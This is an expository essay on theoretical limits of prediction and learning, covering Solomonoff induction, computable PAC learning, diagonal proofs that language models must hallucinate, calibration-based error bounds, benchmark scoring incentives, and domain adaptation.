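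If a program of ℓ bits produces the true sequence, it always contributes 2^(−ℓ) to the weight of the data, so the weight never falls below 2^(−ℓ). Each time the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the weight at least halves. This can happen at most ℓ times, so the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes on a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, however long the sequence continues.

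When the source involves chance, even the best predictor makes mistakes. Sterkenburg gives a similar bound for that case, measuring error by the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to each bit that occurred. For every computable source, the predictor's total error exceeds the total error from using the true probabilities by at most a constant.

The diagonal argument implies that this predictor is not computable. If it were, the sequence that always contradicts it would be computable too, and the predictor would make infinitely many mistakes on that sequence. A program can approximate the predictor's probabilities by running more programs for longer, but cannot in general compute how close the approximation is. The user has to stop at some point to make a prediction. Sterkenburg points out that a computable rule for stopping turns the procedure into a computable predictor,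 which fails on some computable sequence. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes that no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the original.

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that Solomonoff solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method exists, because a method has to be something that people can carry out. Sterkenburg's conclusion is the one that matters for the reliability of real systems. No single program can predict every computable sequence with finitely many mistakes on each, but missing information is not the obstacle, because Solomonoff's bound shows that the data are sufficient.

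### Predicting all simple sequences

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no short program can learn every simple sequence. Here, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Any program that learns all sequences of Kolmogorov complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

The proof uses the sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor's code and a short instruction to reverse each guess, so the sequence is at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor. Since the predictor fails on this sequence, the sequence's complexity must exceed n, and the predictor's complexity must exceed n minus that constant.

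Predictors of nearly this size exist. One of them runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and follows one whose output matches the data. Some of these programs stop producing output, so the predictor stores the number of programs that produce output forever and uses it to determine when to stop waiting for the others. For n = 1,000, storing this number takes about 1,021 bits. No program can calculate the number for every n, because such a program could be used to build a predictor much smaller than Legg's theorem allows.

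Legg also shows that for any consistent formal system, there is a value of n above which nobody can prove within the system that a given predictor learns all these sequences. Otherwise, a short program could search through the proofs and find such a predictor, which would again be too small. Legg estimates this value at around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and universal computer.

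These results depend on sequences that are extremely slow to compute. A single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program produces the n-th bit in fewer than 2^n steps for all large enough n. This predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, so it is far too slow to use.

If predictors also have to be fast, the problem returns, because computing a predictor's guess and then reversing it takes almost no longer than computing the guess. A predictor that needs one second per guess therefore fails on some sequence that takes about a second per bit to produce. That sequence may be an everyday pattern if the predictor is crude, as when alternating bits defeat the majority rule. The obvious way to produce one that defeats a sophisticated predictor is to run a copy of the predictor, which an attacker with access to it could do.

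### PAC learning by programs

PAC learning is less demanding than predicting every bit, since it allows a small error rate and draws the inputs at random. *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers* proves that a program can learn any computable yes-or-no function in this sense if it decides when it has seen enough examples. When inputs are finite strings, memorising answers can be enough, because nearly all the inputs from any given source fall in some finite set.

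Standard PAC learning fixes the number of examples in advance, which rules out the class of all computable functions. Sterkenburg showed that finite VC dimension is not enough for Agarwal and colleagues' computable PAC learning, where the learner must be a program that halts on every set of examples. The class must also meet the condition in *Find a witness or shatter* that, for some k, a program can take any k + 1 inputs and output a labelling of them that no function in the class produces.

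A class of VC dimension 1 can fail this test. For every program e and every number k, reserve a separate block of k + 1 inputs and run e on it. If e halts and names a labelling, add to the class a function that has this labelling on the block and answers no everywhere else. Also add the function that always answers no. Every program now fails the test, because any labelling it names on one of its own blocks occurs in the class. But each block contributes at most one function with any yes answers, so the class cannot label two inputs in every possible way.

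This class is easy to learn if the learner doesn't have to halt on every set of examples. If every example is labelled no, the learner outputs the function that always answers no. If one is labelled yes, the learner runs the program for that block and outputs the function it finds. About 460 examples are enough for 1% error with 99% confidence. However, a single mislabelled example could direct the learner to a block whose program never halts. A time limit would not solve this, because no program can calculate how long the limit needs to be.

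Similar gaps exist in other settings. *On computable learning of continuous features* (2021) constructs a PAC learnable class for which no program can both choose its rule from within the class and calculate how many examples it needs. Gourdeau and colleagues found a computable dimension that determines which classes a program can learn when questions have any fixed number of possible answers.

All these examples require infinite classes. A neural network of fixed size whose parameters have a fixed number of digits can represent only finitely many functions. A program can try them all and keep the one with the fewest errors, even if the labels are noisy, so the only obstacle to learning such a class is the time this takes.

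## Proofs that every language model must hallucinate

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to continue or answer the text it receives. A hallucination is a false output that the model presents as true. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved that for any training procedure, there is a possible world in which the resulting model hallucinates. Their proof takes the diagonal argument used against sequence predictors and applies it to questions and answers. The theorems are correct, but drawing conclusions about real models from them requires a further argument.

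### One right answer for every input

In this formal setting, a world is a function f that gives one correct output for every finite string of text. A model is a program that halts with an output on every string. It trains on one pair of input and correct output at a time, passing through a series of states: untrained, trained on one pair, trained on two, and so on. The model hallucinates with respect to f if every state is wrong on at least one string.

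This standard is strict, because a state that is wrong on one string counts the same as one that is wrong on all of them. But it is also lenient, because it ignores all errors before the first perfect state. Xu and colleagues give the example of worlds where the correct output is 0 on all but finitely many strings. A model that outputs 0 for every string it has not seen becomes perfect once its training data have covered the exceptions, so by the definition it does not hallucinate, though it may have made a billion mistakes by then.

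Theorem 1 covers any set of models that a program can list. The proof numbers all the states of all the models from 0, and likewise all the strings. It then applies the diagonal argument by defining the correct output for string i as the string listed right after state i's output for string i. A program can produce both lists and run every state, so f, the function that gives these correct outputs, is computable.

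Theorem 2 raises the number of errors per state from one to infinitely many. The correct output for string i now differs from the outputs of states 0 through i. State 5 is then wrong on string 5 and every later string, so it can be right on at most five strings. This construction needs an unlimited number of possible outputs. If the only outputs were yes and no, for example, two states that disagreed on a string could not both be wrong.

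Theorem 3 follows from applying the first two theorems to a set containing one model. For every model, there is a computable truth f on which each of the model's states makes infinitely many errors. This f depends on the model, and a different model that computes f makes no errors in that world.

Theorems 1 and 2 give a single truth that every model on a list gets wrong on some input, so no model on the list can compute it. All existing LLMs run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length, and a program can list all polynomial-time models. So one computable truth exists that they all get wrong on some input, and computing it takes longer than polynomial time.

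Xu and colleagues also apply the argument to orderings, such as a ranking of films. The model learns how the first 2n items compare with one another and then must predict which of the next two ranks higher. The opponent ranks them the other way round and repeats the procedure with the next pair, so the model is wrong at every stage. The comparisons the model has seen do not determine how the new items compare. Each stage therefore repeats the example with four inputs, and abstaining would be reasonable if the model could do so.

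### Problems that are too hard to compute

Another way to find a truth that a model gets wrong is to choose a problem whose answer it cannot compute. Xu and colleagues list several. For some of them, this limit depends on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, which implies that certain problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

| Models that must fail | Problem | Reason | Extra assumption |
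|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial-time | List all strings of length n over two letters | Needs at least about 2^n steps | None |
| Polynomial-time | Subset sum: do some of these n integers add up to q? | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Polynomial-time | Satisfiability: can this logical formula be true? | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Polynomial-time | Does one propositional formula follow from another? | co-NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
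| Polynomial-time and exponential-time | Presburger arithmetic: statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication | Needs at least about 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some constant c | None |
| All programs | Learn every computable ordering | Diagonal argument | None |
| All programs | Solve every computable problem | Theorem 3 | None |
| All programs | Does one first-order formula follow from another? | Undecidable | None |

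Most of these problems exist independently of any model, so they are more plausible sources of real error than the diagonal worlds. But they are hard only in the worst case. A polynomial-time model can be right on most satisfiability questions, even if it cannot be right on all of them. The answer to the first problem contains 2^n strings, so no person or machine could write it out quickly.

Between December 2023 and May 2024, Xu and colleagues asked five models to list all strings of a given length over the letters a and b. Llama 2 succeeded up to length 2, Llama 3 up to length 3, GPT-3.5 up to length 5 and two versions of GPT-4 up to length 6. All failed at length 7, where the full answer has 128 strings and 896 characters. The models could produce far longer answers, so the exponential growth of the answer's length does not explain this failure.

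In another test, the models had to return the fifth character of a string, and all five failed on strings of 256 characters or more. This task is easy to compute, and the same paper proves that some model can learn it. Both experiments found real errors, but these are evidence of causes other than those the theorems describe. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain hallucinations on problems that a model can compute.

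They also concede that Theorem 3 is "inapplicable" to models with external knowledge sources, such as search engines, calculators and code interpreters, because these models receive information about f from something other than training examples. This is right for a database of facts about f, since the database depends on f and the opponent can no longer design f against the combined system. But the theorem still applies to a model with a calculator, because the two together are still one program, fixed in advance, and the diagonal argument produces an f on which that program fails.

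### From the formal world to the real one

Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, because the formal world is part of the real world and real models are programs. The second reason is true, at least if the model's output does not depend on chance. The first does not support the conclusion. The theorem shows that for each model there is some function f such that the model answers wrongly when f defines the correct answers. But the real world has its own correct answers, and the proof does not show that f gives those answers.

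Other researchers have repeated the inference. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the theorem to practical applications on the grounds that real models are a subset of computable ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) presents the diagonal theorems as limits that no architecture or amount of scaling can overcome. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites them in discussing a theoretical ceiling.

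A weaker conclusion does hold in the real world, which is that every deterministic model gets at least one question wrong. Suppose someone asks such a model which string comes immediately after its own answer in a list of all strings. The question has a definite answer, which another program could find by running the model, but the model itself is wrong whatever it outputs. This error is harmless because nobody needs to know the answer.

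The halting problem gives a less artificial example. Mohsin and colleagues show that any program that always answers whether other programs halt is wrong infinitely often. If it made only finitely many errors, adding a table of corrections would turn it into a program that decides the halting problem, which is impossible. Unlike the truths in Theorems 1 to 3, the truth about which programs halt is not computable. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) describes such results about models that must always answer as immediate consequences of classical theorems. The results show that every such model gets some answers wrong, but not how often it is wrong about the questions people ask.

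Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, raises three objections to the formal setting. Real inputs and outputs have limited length, so there are finitely many, and the training data could in principle include them all. Most questions have more than one correct answer. And the definition of hallucination counts "I don't know" as an error.

The objection that a question can have several correct answers is easy to answer. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) restates the diagonal theorem for such questions, and the proof needs only a set of correct answers that excludes the model's answer. Abstention is a more serious problem for the theorem, because a model that can always acceptably decline to answer need never be wrong. Xu and colleagues reply that a model may decline as many questions as it likes, but once it answers one from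 outside its training data, that answer is wrong in some world. This is true, but again it doesn't show that the answer is wrong in the actual world.

### Infinitely many errors can be rare

Even in a hostile world, a learner can make infinitely many errors but make them rarely, as the learner with a slightly misplaced cut-off did. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that the same is true of language models.

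In their setting, the truth assigns each input a set of acceptable outputs, and a model hallucinates if its output is outside that set. They first prove a stronger diagonal theorem than Xu and colleagues did, with one fixed truth on which every program makes infinitely many errors. That truth cannot be computable, since a program that computed it would make no errors. They then prove that, for every truth and every source of inputs, enough training data will make the probability of a hallucination as small as anyone likes. This second result requires that the training inputs come independently from the same source as the later questions, and that all the training answers be acceptable.

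The learner in the proof memorises its training examples. It repeats the stored answer for any input it has seen and outputs an empty string otherwise. If an empty string is never acceptable, the learner is wrong on nearly every possible input. But long inputs are rare, and with enough data the learner will have seen almost all the short ones that occur with any frequency.

For example, suppose that inputs consist of 26 letters and a space, and that at least 99% of them have no more than 10 characters. There are k ≈ 2.1 × 10^14 strings of this length or shorter. Inputs that are too long account for at most 1% of the probability. Among the short strings, set aside the rarest ones, as many as fit within another 1%. Each remaining string has a probability of at least 0.01/k, so the chance that m examples all miss it is at most e^(−0.01m/k). The chance that the examples miss even one of these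 strings is at most

k × e^(−0.01m/k).

This falls below 0.02 once m exceeds 100k × ln(50k), or about 8 × 10^17 examples. The learner's error rate is then below 2% with at least 98% confidence. Suzuki and colleagues count the strings more crudely, and their formula gives about 2 × 10^19 examples for the same error rate and confidence. With a limit of 20 characters instead of 10, still shorter than many questions, their formula would give about 8 × 10^33. Xu and colleagues put the usual size of a training corpus at trillions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, so even 8 × 10^17 examples is far more than such a corpus contains.

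A better training method would not avoid the problem. If the source produces all short strings equally often and any string can be the correct output, the worst-case no-free-lunch theorem applies. With k/2 examples, about 10^14, every training method has an expected error rate of at least one half on some ground truth. This sample size is far smaller than 8 × 10^17, but both numbers grow exponentially with input length. If nothing is known about input length, no sample size chosen in advance is enough for every source.

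The hard-to-learn truth in this lower bound is computable, so assuming that the truth is computable does not reduce the number of examples needed. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that success with a practical amount of data requires stronger assumptions about natural language, and that without them a learner will do no better than the one that memorises. This lower bound is a more relevant limit on real models than the diagonal theorems, because it concerns the probability of error and applies to short inputs. But it no longer holds if the possible truths share enough structure, as the PAC bound for small classes shows.

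Suzuki and colleagues insist that a reply to the diagonal theorems cannot assume that the truth is computable, because those theorems depend on there being uncountably many possible truths. This is correct for their own version, in which every program fails on the same truth, but the truths in Xu and colleagues' theorems are computable, and there are only countably many computable truths. Suzuki and colleagues also write that learning is possible whenever the truth belongs to a known countable set, such as the computable functions. This holds for a learner that has a list of the set, but no program can list all the computable functions. This mistake does not affect their main result, which covers every truth, computable or not.

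Suzuki and colleagues argue that hallucinations are negligible in practice if their probability is small enough, and compare them with errors in data compression. Claude Shannon's source coding theorem allows a code to fail on very many messages, provided they are improbable. Suzuki and colleagues accept that the comparison may not suit every application. An error in a medical dose, for instance, can matter even if it is rare.

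Bowen Xu objects to the assumption that future questions come from the same source as the training data. For example, a robot on an unfamiliar planet cannot rely on patterns it learned on Earth. He concludes that errors are inevitable in an open world, where the future may differ from the past. The objection removes the guarantee, but it does not show that errors will occur, because a model may generalise correctly to new conditions even if nobody could have proved beforehand that it would.

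### The same question in different words

*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) derives infinitely many errors from a different requirement, consistency. A consistent system always answers, and if it is right about a question in one phrasing, it is also right about every equivalent phrasing. The paper proves that for some collections of problems, a program can solve every problem when each comes in one fixed phrasing, but no program can solve them in all phrasings.

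One example is about chemotherapy. A patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ per second, and the total time should be as short as possible. With a₁ = 1/10 and a₂ = 1/2, the best plan is 2 seconds of the second treatment and none of the first. In general, the best plan uses only the faster treatment, and if the two rates are equal, any split of the time is correct.

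The phrasings differ because the rates are described by programs. A program describes a number if, for every n, it can output a fraction within 2^(−n) of that number. Many programs describe 1/2, for example. A system can compare two rates by running their programs at higher and higher precision until the results are clearly different. This works whenever the rates differ, but if they are equal, the comparison never ends.

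A simplified version of the paradox shows how this leads to errors. In this version, a collection of problems contains only one tie, in which both rates are 1/2. If each problem has one fixed phrasing, a program can store the tie's phrasing with a correct answer and use the comparison method for everything else. It then answers every problem in the collection correctly. If it is given another phrasing of the tie, it runs forever but never gives a wrong answer.

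Now suppose a system has to answer every phrasing. An opponent sets the second rate to exactly 1/2 and writes a program for the first rate that simulates the system on this very question, outputting 1/2 while the simulation runs. If the system eventually chooses the first treatment most of the time, the program makes the first rate slightly lower than 1/2, and otherwise slightly higher. The program's earlier outputs are still valid approximations, but the system has chosen the wrong treatment. The opponent can produce infinitely many such questions by varying the program.

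Bastounis and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it is more than 0.1 away from every exact solution, but these errors have little effect on the total time. When the two rates are almost equal, giving all the time to the slower treatment takes only slightly longer than the best plan. If a system only had to find a plan that takes close to the shortest possible time, it could always succeed.

The paradox also disappears if the rates are ordinary fractions or decimals, which a program can compare in a finite number of steps. Bastounis and colleagues introduce consistency with two versions of a question about whether Lisa, at 179 cm, is taller than John, at 178 cm, and the theorem does not prevent a system from answering both correctly. No computable function correctly answers every phrasing in the paradox, so restricting the world to computable truths excludes the paradox. The same restriction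 excludes the halting problem, although Bastounis and colleagues prove that their problems are strictly easier than that one.

The opponent's question has to contain the system's code. Bastounis and colleagues show that the rest of the question needs at most about 3,300 characters in the programming language MATLAB. For a model with 70 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, the question would be about 140 gigabytes long. Bastounis and colleagues reply that only the part of the code that handles such arithmetic is necessary, but it is unclear which part of a neural network that would be. They also argue that a system with human-level intelligence must accept questions of any length, since a person with a scrollbar can find the last digit of a string of zeros that ends in 1, however long it is.

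A second program cannot reliably detect the errors, even if it has a correct answer to compare with. At a tie there are many correct answers, so one that differs from the known answer may also be right. Random guessing does not help either, because Bastounis and colleagues prove that any randomised checker that is right with probability above one half on every question in some set can be converted into one that is always right on that set.

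Their remedy is to let the system say "I don't know" after a time limit that the user chooses. In the simplified example, if the system finds a difference between the two rates before time runs out, it gives the correct answer and can prove it. Otherwise it abstains, so it is never wrong. It can solve any given problem except the tie if the time limit is long enough. However, no program can abstain on the ties and answer everything else, even without a time limit, so a user who gets "I don't know" cannot tell in general whether more time would help.

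Imamura proves that, if the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, no program that always halts can answer yes to every statement they prove and no to every statement they refute. This holds even if the program may abstain on all other statements. For any program that always halts, consider a statement that means "this program answers no to this statement". If the program answers no, a record of its run proves the statement, so it should have answered yes. If it answers yes or abstains, the record refutes the statement, so it should have answered no.

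A program that is allowed to run forever can meet the requirement by searching for a proof or a disproof. A program can decide every statement in Presburger arithmetic, so the limit does not apply there, but Xu and colleagues include it in their list of hard problems because of the time this takes.

Abstaining to avoid errors can also sacrifice many correct answers, even where no theorem rules out perfect answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* reports a simulation in which a model's confidence was well calibrated, meaning it matched the share of answers that were correct. Reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% still required discarding 52% of the model's correct answers, because calibrated confidence does not necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones.

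## Errors on questions the training data do not settle

The diagonal proofs need a truth designed to contradict the model, but models can also get ordinary facts wrong. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a name, so if the date is missing from the training data, a model that gives one will almost certainly be wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower bound on error rates from facts of this kind. The bound applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of existing text, and holds even if that text contains no falsehoods.

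### Producing valid text and recognising it

The proof compares two tasks. One is to produce a valid text, where "I don't know" counts as valid. The other is to judge whether a given text is valid. Half of the texts to judge come from the same source as the training data, so they are all valid, and the other half are erroneous texts picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge. If there are |E| plausible erroneous texts, the judge accepts a text when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

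error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where the error rate is the probability that the model produces an erroneous text, the misclassification rate is the judge's share of wrong verdicts, and |V| is the number of valid texts.

The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. The theorem needs only a weak version of this. Here δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts the judge accepts and the share of those texts in the source of the training data. A model is calibrated in this sense if δ is zero. This kind of calibration concerns how well the model imitates the frequencies of its training text, which is different from having accurate confidence in its answers.

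The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and the proof relates each to errors in the model's own output. Each erroneous text the judge accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate, but the model produces that text with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Rejecting valid texts that make up a share b of the training source adds b/2 to the misclassification rate. A calibrated model must produce rejected texts with the same total probability b. At most |V|/|E| of this can come from valid texts, since there are only |V| of them, each with probability at most 1/|E|, so the rest must come from erroneous texts.

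Suppose the model has to give the birthday of someone absent from its training data, and it assigns each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. Its only error is rejecting the correct date, which carries half the weight in the test, so its misclassification rate is one half. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

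Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model produced the accepted texts too often or too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by a common factor and rescaling the rest would improve its predictions. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the rate at which such a change improves them. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment will therefore have δ close to zero once training has settled. But calibration does not require knowledge, since a model that gives every text the same probability also has a δ of zero.

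### Facts that appear once

A second theorem estimates the error rate for arbitrary facts, whose correct answers are random and independent. The estimate is based on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

The model need not be wrong about the facts that appear once, since it can memorise them. Their number matters because it indicates how many facts never appear. If someone removes one training example at random, the chance that its person no longer appears in the data is exactly the singleton rate. The chance that the next question concerns a person missing from the full data is about the same. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

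The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* then uses the fact that missing answers cannot influence training, so it can treat them as if they were drawn at random after training ends. Every candidate answer then has the same chance of being correct, whichever ones the model prefers. The judge's verdicts on missing facts are therefore wrong half the time on average. These mistakes add half the probability that a question concerns a missing fact to the judge's overall error rate, and doubling that amount gives the full probability.

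With N training examples, a singleton rate s and at least |E| wrong answers to every question, the full bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

and it holds with at least 99% probability. For birthdays with s = 20%, a calibrated model's guaranteed error rate is about 18% with 100 million examples, but under 8% with one million. The bound cannot be much higher, because a simple calibrated learner nearly achieves it. This learner memorises every answer it has seen and picks a date at random for everyone else. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 20.1%.

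Kalai and colleagues extended a result that Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), which did not cover questions put to the model or the option of declining to answer. They report that experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely confirmed the relationship between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

The theorem can hold in an ordinary world. A table of birthdays is finite, and therefore computable, and it contains no contradictions, but it isn't simple. A random date takes about 8.5 bits to specify, so the birthdays of a million people take about 8.5 million bits, and no shorter program is likely to produce them. These records are long even if the laws of physics are short. The theorem would no longer apply if we assumed that the whole truth is simple, but only because that assumption excludes such records from the world. Like Wolpert's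 theorem, the proof gives all possible answers equal weight, but it does so only for facts where that assumption is reasonable.

The bound disappears when the facts are repeated in the training data. Country capitals all appear many times, so their singleton rate is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. A search engine can also supply a missing fact, though some facts, such as unlisted birthdays, cannot be found that way.

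Models also make mistakes that missing data do not explain. References to books and articles tend to appear in several places, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor internal representation may be the cause, and give an extreme example. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. It therefore makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", although the first should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two openings are equally common and these are the only two endings, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

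### Declining to answer

A model can avoid errors despite the bound by abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the paper, that a model makes no errors if it always says "I don't know" or only repeats texts from an error-free collection. Such models are not calibrated. For example, suppose the training text answers 90% of birthday questions and says "I don't know" to the other 10%. A model that always declines says "I don't know" ten times as often as the source does, so δ is 0.9 and the bound does not rule out an error rate of zero. A calibrated model would imitate the source, declining 10% of the time and naming a date otherwise. Adding more "I don't know" examples to the training data makes the model decline more often, but not specifically when it lacks the answer.

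A system that people want to use for answers rather than for imitating text loses little by giving up this kind of calibration. The theorem does not require a model to stay calibrated through the further training that developers do after pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. It adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer.

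Released models still guess, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Only one of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

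As a remedy, they propose subtracting L points for a wrong answer and stating this rule in the question. A guess that is right with probability q then has an expected score of q − (1 − q)L, which is positive only if q is above L/(1 + L). Penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%.

They tested this with four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. This should work well for an arbitrary fact such as a birthday, since two random guesses would agree only one time in 365. The table gives the results for questions that did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores at penalties of 0 and 1.

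| Model | Correct | Correct with safeguard | Wrong | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it also reduced the accuracy of every model, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model used its second answer to choose the better of the two instead of abstaining.)

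Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of a model's answers were correct, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence. Stating the rule made the models abstain more in all cases except one, though not nearly enough.

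More recent models still differ widely. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October 2026, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

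Hallucination rates among leading models range from 4% to 59%. That range is too wide to be explained by a law of learning, so the rates mostly reflect how developers train their models to handle uncertainty. A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows much. On the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which covers models up to GPT-6 Astra, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. The highest accuracy was 67%, for Claude Fable 5.1. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a model with 60% accuracy and a rate of 59% gives a wrong answer to about 24% of all questions.

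### When the inputs change

The birthday theorem assumes that later questions come from the same source as the training examples, as PAC learning does. Without that assumption, a learner can fail even if the truth is very simple.

*Domain adaptation* is the task of learning from one source of inputs in order to do well on another. The learner receives inputs with correct answers from the training source, and inputs without answers from the new source. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied three assumptions that might make this possible:

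- Same answers: an input has the same correct answer whichever source it comes from. Researchers call this covariate shift.
- Similar inputs: any two candidate rules disagree about equally often on both sources.
- A shared rule: some candidate rule has a low error rate on both sources.

A rule with a low error rate on the training data also has a low error rate on new data if the two sources have similar inputs and some candidate rule does well on both. Let λ be the lowest combined error rate that any candidate rule achieves on the two sources. Let d be the distance between the sources, defined as twice the largest difference, over all pairs of candidate rules, between how often the pair disagrees on one source and how often it disagrees on the other. Any candidate rule's error rates on the two sources then differ by at most λ + d. With λ = 1% and d = 3%, a rule that is wrong on 2% of training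 inputs is wrong on at most 6% of new ones. Assuming that each input has the same correct answer in both sources does not help if either of the other two assumptions is missing.

To see why the shared rule is necessary, suppose that the training source produces odd numbers between 1 and 1,000, for which the correct answer is always no, and the new source produces even numbers in the same range. Each candidate rule answers yes below some cut-off and no above it. The two sources are similar, since any stretch of the number line contains nearly the same share of the odd numbers as of the even numbers. No input has different answers in the two sources, because they have no inputs in common. But the correct answer for even numbers could be no for all of them or yes for all of them. The learner's data are the same in both cases, so its error rates on even numbers in the two cases add up to 100%,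 and in at least one case it is wrong at least half the time.

The new inputs must also resemble the training inputs. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with the answer yes up to 95 and no above that, and the new inputs all lie between 100 and 105. If the new answers are all no, a cut-off at 95 is perfect on both sources. If they are all yes, the rule "always yes" is perfect on the new source and wrong on only 5% of the training inputs. A good shared rule exists in both cases, but a learner cannot tell from the data which rule it is.

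This result still holds if we restrict which rules can be true. Suppose a learner sees answers only for odd numbers. The rules "always no" and "yes if the number is even" give the same answers for those numbers, so no number of odd examples can distinguish them. Both rules are computable and consistent and have very short programs, and a class containing only these two has VC dimension 1. A learner that prefers the simplest rule will choose "always no", which is wrong on every even number if the other rule is true.

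The answer for a single even number would settle the matter. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that the situation can be "drastically different" when some labelled examples from the new source are available. Methods that only make the two sources look alike are a poor substitute for such examples. One popular technique trains a network to hide which source an input came from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this cannot create labels where the training source has no information. In the example, hiding whether a number is odd or even would make the sources look identical, but the learner would know no more about the even numbers than before.

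Another common technique, reweighting, gives extra weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues constructed two tasks with the same training data and the same new inputs. Reweighting reduces the error rate on new inputs from 100% to nearly zero in one task, but raises it from nearly zero to 100% in the other, where the correct answers change between the training data and the new inputs.

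Stronger assumptions can make learning possible, but it may still require many examples. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* assumes that the sources are closely related and that the truth belongs to a small known class. The total number of examples needed still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of these examples can be inputs from the new source without answers, which are usually easy to collect.

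### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A system that cannot answer reliably on unfamiliar inputs could abstain on them if it can recognise them. Recognising them is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The learner trains only on familiar inputs and must then tell familiar from unfamiliar ones in a mixture of both. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no method can do this in general, and identified conditions under which it becomes possible.

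One obstacle is overlap, where an input could be either familiar or unfamiliar. The detector should accept such an input if unfamiliar inputs are rare and reject it if they are common. The training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, so they carry no information about how common those inputs are.

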